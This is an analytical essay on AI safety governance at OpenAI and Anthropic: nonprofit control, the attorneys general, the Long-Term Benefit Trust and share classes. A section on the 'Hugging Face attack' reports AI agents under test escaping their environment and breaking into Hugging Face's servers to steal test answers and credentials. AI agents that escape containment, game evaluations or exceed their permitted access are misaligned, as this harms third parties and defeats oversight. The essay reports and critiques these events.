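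Kolter gave the most encouraging evidence when he testified in court in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that it has. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or for how long, so they can't tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI's business.

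Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, worried the critics more. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", which is roughly the division of labor in the abandoned 2024 plan.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which another group of critics published a year after the agreement, judged that the Foundation had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It was harsher on safety, counting four safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved in about two years and objecting that OpenAI had removed references to safety from its mission statement. Fried thinks the change of wording matters little, because the states still require the Foundation to focus on safety. Counting dissolved teams can also mislead, because their work may continue elsewhere. When OpenAI reorganized its work on catastrophic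 risks in 2025, it said it had spread the work across teams under one advisory group.

The criticism of directors' outside interests is harder to answer. The *Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, which does business with OpenAI, and has promised to stay out of decisions where the two companies' interests conflict.

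### Musk loses in court

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI. He sued in 2024, arguing that he had given his $44 million on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which made it harder for OpenAI to set a low value on them.

Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit. His office did not see how the suit served California's public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). On May 18, 2026, a federal jury decided against Musk because he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to its donors.

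The trial still helped OpenAI's other critics by making public Kolter's testimony, Taylor's remark and much of the evidence on directors' investments. Musk was an awkward ally for the AI safety community because his company would have gained from any harm to OpenAI, but few people in the community could have paid for a case of that size.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test. They ran programs on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. The attack lasted two and a half days, and OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the break-in.

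The coalition's report lists earlier warnings. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

The new safeguards did little to prevent this. The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, but OpenAI had not released these models. Its authority over safety practices also covered testing, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the warnings. The rule that directors must consider only the mission affects an engineer's decision about whether to stop an experiment only if the directors turn it into instructions that staff follow.

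Afterwards, OpenAI published technical and independent reports on the attack, built more isolated test environments and added monitoring. In August it paused some training and testing of a new model, Astra, which was nearing the highest danger level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules. The coalition welcomed this but noted that OpenAI had not updated those rules since April 2025 and was working out the safeguards only once it needed them.

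California sued on November 16. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses both the Foundation and the company of misleading the public about their safeguards. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with already public material.

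OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems. But the coalition considers OpenAI's incident the most serious, and the dispute over disclosure is separate from how common such incidents are.

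The state's legal claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, which it could bring against any company. Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the total would be only $400,000, though courts can count violations by the number of people misled. The court orders he wants matter more, because they would let a judge require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

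### Waiting for the stock market

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Days later, 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into its treatment of users, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In September, OpenAI ruled out listing that year and gave safety as the reason, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026).

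If safety was the real reason for delaying its IPO, OpenAI gave up something valuable for its mission. Investors' doubts may also have played a part. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its target for a private funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after interest fell short. It was also waiting while state officials investigated it.

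The listing will put pressure on the Foundation's control. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure to investors. If investors then offer a lower price because of the Foundation's powers, the company will have a new reason to weaken those powers. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for changes. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive the listing.

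### Who won the concessions?

The attorneys general seem to have done the most to keep the nonprofit in control. Delaware opened its review in October 2024 after news of the plan, and Bonta said a year later that his office had been investigating for a year and a half. Both offices had therefore started before the petition and open letter of April 2025. According to Delaware, OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from the two officials. OpenAI also credited them, along with civic leaders.

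The officials had leverage over OpenAI because billions of dollars from investors depended on finishing the restructuring. Rose Chan Loui, the nonprofit-law specialist, suspected that the deadlines were meant to hurry the officials. But the deadlines could also put pressure on OpenAI, which stood to lose $20 billion if the officials took too long, a larger loss than any open letter could have threatened.

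The safety terms probably owe more to the community. In the Blue Cross conversions, regulators focused on getting a fair price. OpenAI's former employees and their allies, like Chan Loui, thought price was the wrong question. One of them asked in Obsolete how much a nonprofit devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology should have accepted for a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943. The final terms on control follow that reasoning, while the 26% stake addresses EyesOnOpenAI's worries about money. The community's influence is an inference, because neither state has explained how it chose the terms and the nonprofit had already created the safety committee.

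Christiano got the board seat for several reasons. The agreement required another independent director but did not require that person to know anything about AI safety. OpenAI's board chose Christiano seven weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, when it badly needed credibility, and the AI safety community had trained and employed someone whose reputation could provide it. Two nonprofits from the same community, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated the attack and published their findings, so the public did not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

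The two attorneys general had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI was set up as a charity in 2015. Chan Loui told Obsolete that emails released in Musk's lawsuit showed the founders chose the nonprofit form largely to help recruit. Researchers who cared about safety were scarce and were among the people the founders most wanted. Their early leverage probably helped produce OpenAI's nonprofit form, which remained after that leverage had faded.

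That form still depends on officials willing to enforce it. California and OpenAI can end their agreement at any time if both consent in writing, without the approval of OpenAI's former employees, donors or critics.

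## What did the AI safety community keep at Anthropic?

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has been a company since its founding in 2021, so no attorney general looks after its mission. The AI safety community therefore has only the protections that the founders and investors wrote into the company's documents. Those protections looked sufficient at the start because many of the founders and investors came from the community.

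### Founders and first investors

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several close colleagues. He has since said they left because they had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, not because of one product or the deal with Microsoft. He was advising Open Philanthropy on AI when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and he had co-written a well-known 2016 paper that turned the community's worries into research problems.

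Anthropic's first money came from the AI safety community. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had also backed DeepMind, led a $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, had supplied about 70% of the $704 million raised by then.

That money gave Bankman-Fried little leverage. Amodei has said the company sold him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX collapsed seven months later, and its bankruptcy managers took over the shares and sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic had sold FTX a stake, so unlike the charities it had nothing to give back.

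Tallinn's influence also had limits. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, published by an institute he had co-founded, which asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for six months. None did, and Anthropic released its first Claude model to customers that month. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, more than 30 times what Tallinn's round had raised. Less than three years after its founding, Anthropic could do without the community's money.

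### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors, and most shareholders want profit. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a shareholder that does not seek profit. The Trust replaced a committee that would eventually have chosen some of the directors, which the 2021 investment documents had already provided for, according to Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

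The Trust owns a special share, called Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The directors choose the chief executive. A trustee who thinks a new model is too dangerous can't forbid its release. The trustee has to persuade the other trustees to pressure or replace the directors, who then have to overrule the managers. Anthropic must also give the Trust notice before certain big steps, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model. The 2024 charter required five days' notice before a sale of half the voting power.

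Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Trustees hold no Anthropic shares and serve renewable one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected new trustees themselves, as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on an effective altruism forum, drew attention to who can enforce the arrangement. The lawyers who designed it had written that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. They did not mention donors, former employees or public officials.

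The Trust's power grew in stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to elect a "gradually increasing number" of directors, and Anthropic promised in its announcement that this would become a majority within four years. Anthropic said it phased in this power so that it could correct mistakes in an untested design, and because young companies work better with few people to consult.

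The trustees gained the right to elect directors faster than they used it. They were due to choose their first director in 2023 but did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. From November 2024 they could elect three of the five directors. The board later grew to seven, and directors chosen by the Trust first made up a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined.

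Kreps resigned the next month. His seat was still empty in early October, according to the post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months the Trust had a majority on paper, but its directors could not have outvoted the others.

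### From effective altruists to a central banker

All five original trustees had worked in effective altruism or AI safety, or ran charities that effective altruists supported. One of them is left.

| Trustee | Known for | On the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health, formerly at GiveWell | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Running RAND, a policy research institute | Original trustee |
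| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | Original trustee |
| Kanika Bahl | Running the health charity Evidence Action | Original trustee |
| Zach Robinson | Running effective altruist organizations | Original trustee |
| Richard Fontaine | Running a national security think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Serving on California's Supreme Court | Until August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Chairing the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
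| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics and advising the government on security | Since October 2026 |

The fifth seat was vacant at the listing. When Robinson left, by then running the Centre for Effective Altruism, he said in a statement published by Anthropic that the leaders' commitment to safety had endured as the company grew. Such statements are rarely critical, but Robinson had seen more of the leadership than almost any outsider.

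Cuéllar's departure is harder to defend. He left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nobody has shown that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But Anthropic (2026) stressed the trustees' independence from management when it announced Bernanke's appointment. A trustee who might later want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

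The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about AI safety for years, concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). None of the four trustees has made a career of studying how AI systems go wrong, so they depend on advisers and the company for answers to technical questions. The directors they have chosen have similar backgrounds. Reuters reported that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The directors who have worked on AI safety are Dario and Daniela Amodei.

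Well-known outsiders have the advantage of public attention. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 could not win over staff or investors, and few people outside the field had heard of most of them. If Bernanke resigned in protest, it would be on front pages around the world. It is unclear, though, whether someone of his standing would start such a fight over a technical risk.

### Who could end the Trust before the listing?

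Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way out if it failed. It announced in 2023 that large majorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but gave no figures. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* published the figures in 2024 from a copy of the charter obtained from the state of Delaware. In this table, preferred shares are the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, and Series A shares are those from the 2021 round.

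| Needed to change the Trust's rights in the 2024 charter | Until November 2025 | After that |
|---|---|---|
| Either: separate votes by group | Majorities of the founders' voting shares, the Series A shares and the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of Series A, 75% of the others |
| Or: one vote by everybody | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |
| In both cases: the board | 75% of directors | 75% of directors |

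The seven founders with special voting rights own roughly equal stakes, so the change raised the number who had to agree in the first route from four to six. On a board of seven, reaching 75% takes six directors, at least three of whom the Trust would have chosen.

The separate Series A vote was the closest the founding community ever came to having a veto at Anthropic. Tallinn led that round, and its investors could have blocked the first route if they still held their shares and voted together. They could have blocked the second only if they and their allies had more than 15% of all votes.

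A more recent reading conflicts with these figures. The pseudonymous writer loops went through the September 2026 charter and found nothing that lets other shareholders override the Trust. Class T could become ordinary stock only if the Trust and several groups of shareholders agreed. AI Lab Watch had noticed similar wording in 2024 but thought that reading "seems crazy", since Anthropic had said the opposite.

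Most likely, the charter protects the Trust, and a separate document, the trust agreement, contains the removal clause. If so, Anthropic told the truth about the clause, and the percentages above apply only to changes to the charter. Outsiders could not check this because the trust agreement was still unpublished.

This secrecy was the most common complaint about the Trust. As late as October 22, 2026, a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) called the Trust opaque and said its terms were undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed for its listing and attached the trust and founder agreements as exhibits, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). For more than three years, Anthropic had asked the public to trust its trustees without publishing the rules for removing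 them. It published the documents because of American securities law, which exists to protect investors.

### Five kinds of shares

Anthropic also used the listing to give its founders more power. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The next month, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the result.

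| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mostly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
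| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the three directors who don't hold the Trust's seats and decides most other shareholder questions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept this arrangement, with one of the Trust's four seats needing an additional approval. The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own about a tenth of the company and cast just over half the votes. Anthropic warned public shareholders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

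If most of the seven founders can't agree how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date. After the founders' share disappears, shareholders will elect directors in three groups for three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

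Ben Mann, who also left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, is not among the seven. Anthropic told Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". So even being in the original group didn't guarantee a say in the founders' share.

None of these share classes restrains the companies that sell Anthropic its computing power. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, mostly without votes, but their contracts can also give them leverage. By Rijo's account, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are left blank in the public filing. Anthropic also had about $70.7 billion in contractual payments due within a year. If the directors delayed a model for six months to test it further, shareholders couldn't punish them, but the company might miss a revenue target and lose money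 it needed to pay for chips. Zinner points out that there is no evidence of a supplier using such rights to pressure Anthropic, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing, which reduces the danger for now.

### Who can end the Trust now?

The old voting thresholds probably ended with the listing, because they gave separate votes to holders of preferred shares, and all five classes after the listing are common stock. The change to common stock also ended the Series A investors' separate vote, which was the community's only formal protection of the Trust.

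Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. If he is right, the employees would do so through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Commentary on the filing is less clear about the exact majority they would need. This could matter a lot, because a simple majority of staff would be much easier to assemble in a crisis than 85%.

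Before the listing, critics worried that investors might use the removal clause to get rid of guardians who stood in the way of profit. Fried and Reiter also assumed that shareholders at large would hold this power, and for that reason considered the clause a sensible safeguard. On Mowshowitz's reading, the threat comes from managers and staff instead of outside investors. The Trust exists to check how Anthropic's managers develop AI, but those managers now control half of what it takes to take away the Trust's power.

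The employees are supposed to be the check on the founders. They gain nothing directly from their Class E shares and lose them if they join a competitor, so a rival can't gain votes by hiring them. But most also own or expect ordinary shares, which a cautious Trust might make less valuable. They also work for the founders and tend to admire them. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and staff, who threatened to leave for Microsoft, together defeated a board that had legal authority over the company. Anthropic seems to have written a similar coalition into its rules, though its staff would at least vote under known terms.

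Even if the Trust ended and Class T disappeared or passed to somebody who didn't share the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, according to the filing. But only shareholders could sue them for ignoring the mission.

### What has the Trust changed?

The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about risk. They were reportedly involved in the limited release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could repair their systems, instead of selling it to everyone.

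That decision gave up sales, so it meets the test of a sacrifice for the mission. It is much weaker evidence of the Trust's leverage, because Anthropic's managers had warned about such dangers for years and may well have decided the same thing on their own. Showing leverage would require a report that managers wanted a wider release and trustees talked them out of it. No Anthropic trustee has given an account comparable to Zico Kolter's testimony about delays at OpenAI, partly because nobody has sued Anthropic over its mission and made trustees testify.

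Anthropic replies that the Trust was never meant to supervise daily business. In 2023 it wrote that the trustees would deal with extreme events and long-range issues, and that most decisions involved no conflict between profit and public benefit. On this view, a quiet Trust is working properly. But Ben & Jerry's also had twenty quiet years, so a quiet period doesn't show that the Trust would hold up in a conflict.

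Anthropic has since started to report publicly on its progress, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) does so under five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with a commentary from the trustees, which gives them a regular place to disagree publicly if they want to, but the company chose the headings and assessed its own progress.

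Anthropic's managers made the company's clearest sacrifice in February 2026, when they refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened far more business than the $200 million contract at stake. Staff had pushed Google into a similar refusal in 2018, but at Anthropic the chief executive took the position himself, and most of the staff seemed proud of it. Many people in the AI safety community applauded the refusal but did not bring it about.

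### The promise to stop

The AI safety community cared most about a different promise, that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The company made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which set levels of dangerous ability for AI models and the safeguards each level required. People who doubted that a safety-minded company should build powerful AI at all could point to the promise as the difference between Anthropic and its competitors.

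Anthropic revised the policy several times, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version relies more on published risk reports, plans for future safeguards and outside review. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, also defended the change. Mowshowitz found the same position in the company's stock market filing: Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it thinks any slowdown must involve the whole industry.

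The argument has some force, because if the most careful laboratory stops and the others don't, less careful companies will have the most powerful systems. Anthropic may also never have been able to keep its promise to pause once billions of dollars depended on the next model. If so, admitting that was more honest than leaving the promise in place.

Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors, who were racing in 2023 too. A company that will pause only if everyone does has promised very little, since no company can arrange that alone. People had also joined Anthropic, invested in it or defended it to skeptical friends because of the earlier promise. They had no way to hold the company to it, because a published policy isn't a contract and the board can change it.

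The Trust did not preserve the promise that the community valued most. The policy had required the board to consult the trustees before changing it, but none of them publicly objected in February 2026, the same month they gained the right to elect four of seven directors. They may have agreed with Kaplan, or they may have objected in private and lost.

### Keeping a distance

Anthropic's leaders had publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the label and thought it somewhat outdated. Members of the movement responded by listing its connections to Anthropic: the early investors, her marriage to Karnofsky, the founders' pledges to give to effective charities, and the first trustees.

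People can agree with effective altruists without adopting the label, and most of Anthropic's thousands of employees have never had anything to do with the movement. There were also good reasons to avoid the label. Bankman-Fried's fraud had disgraced it, and by 2025 officials close to President Trump were using it to portray the company as part of a campaign to frighten people into regulating AI. The critics thought Anthropic was not being candid because it played down a history that explained a good deal about its staff and investors.

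One of Emerson's four remedies for a weaker party is to offer the stronger party status it wants. In 2021, the community's approval helped Anthropic recruit researchers and raise money. By 2025, that approval could lose Anthropic political allies in Washington, so threatening to withdraw the approval had become less effective.

Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz considered this a brief mention in a document that mostly treats keeping AI under control as ordinary engineering. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is partly a legal document and partly an advertisement, so it may be a poor guide to what the founders believe. But investors may object if the company later spends heavily on something its prospectus barely mentioned.

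### Do the founders stand in for the community?

In its filing, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of the mission. Their record partly supports this. They left OpenAI over how it was run, gave up Pentagon business, held back a model they could have sold and pledged most of their wealth to charity. They also understand the technology, unlike most of the trustees. Three directors elected by investors would probably have pressed for faster releases.

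But the Trust could already have outvoted those three, as long as it filled its seats. Mergers also need the board's approval, so the directors it appointed could have refused to sell the company. Protection from investors therefore explains only some of the founders' extra power. The rest protects the founders' own position, including against the Trust if Mowshowitz is right.

Whether the founders' control is good for the mission depends on their judgment. Founders who act on beliefs they share with the community are not giving way to it, so disagreements are a better test of its leverage. The two sides have disagreed over the promise to pause and over using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz calls using AI to build better AI the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Many people in AI safety consider it the most dangerous thing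 a laboratory could do. The founders made the decision in both disputes, and the community could only write about it.

So the seven founders' control has replaced the community's influence, though it may preserve many of the community's ideas for as long as they hold them. Running a company worth more than a trillion dollars may lead the founders to see its growth as the best way to make AI safe. They may be right, but the community can't remove them if they are wrong.

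The Trust will matter more when fewer than three founders remain, which could be decades away. By then, trustees chosen by earlier trustees will elect most of the directors. Each round of appointments so far has taken the Trust further from AI safety research. OpenAI's nonprofit board now includes Christiano, one of Anthropic's original trustees. Anthropic's trustees could fill their empty seat with someone like him if three of the four agreed, but nobody outside the Trust can make them.
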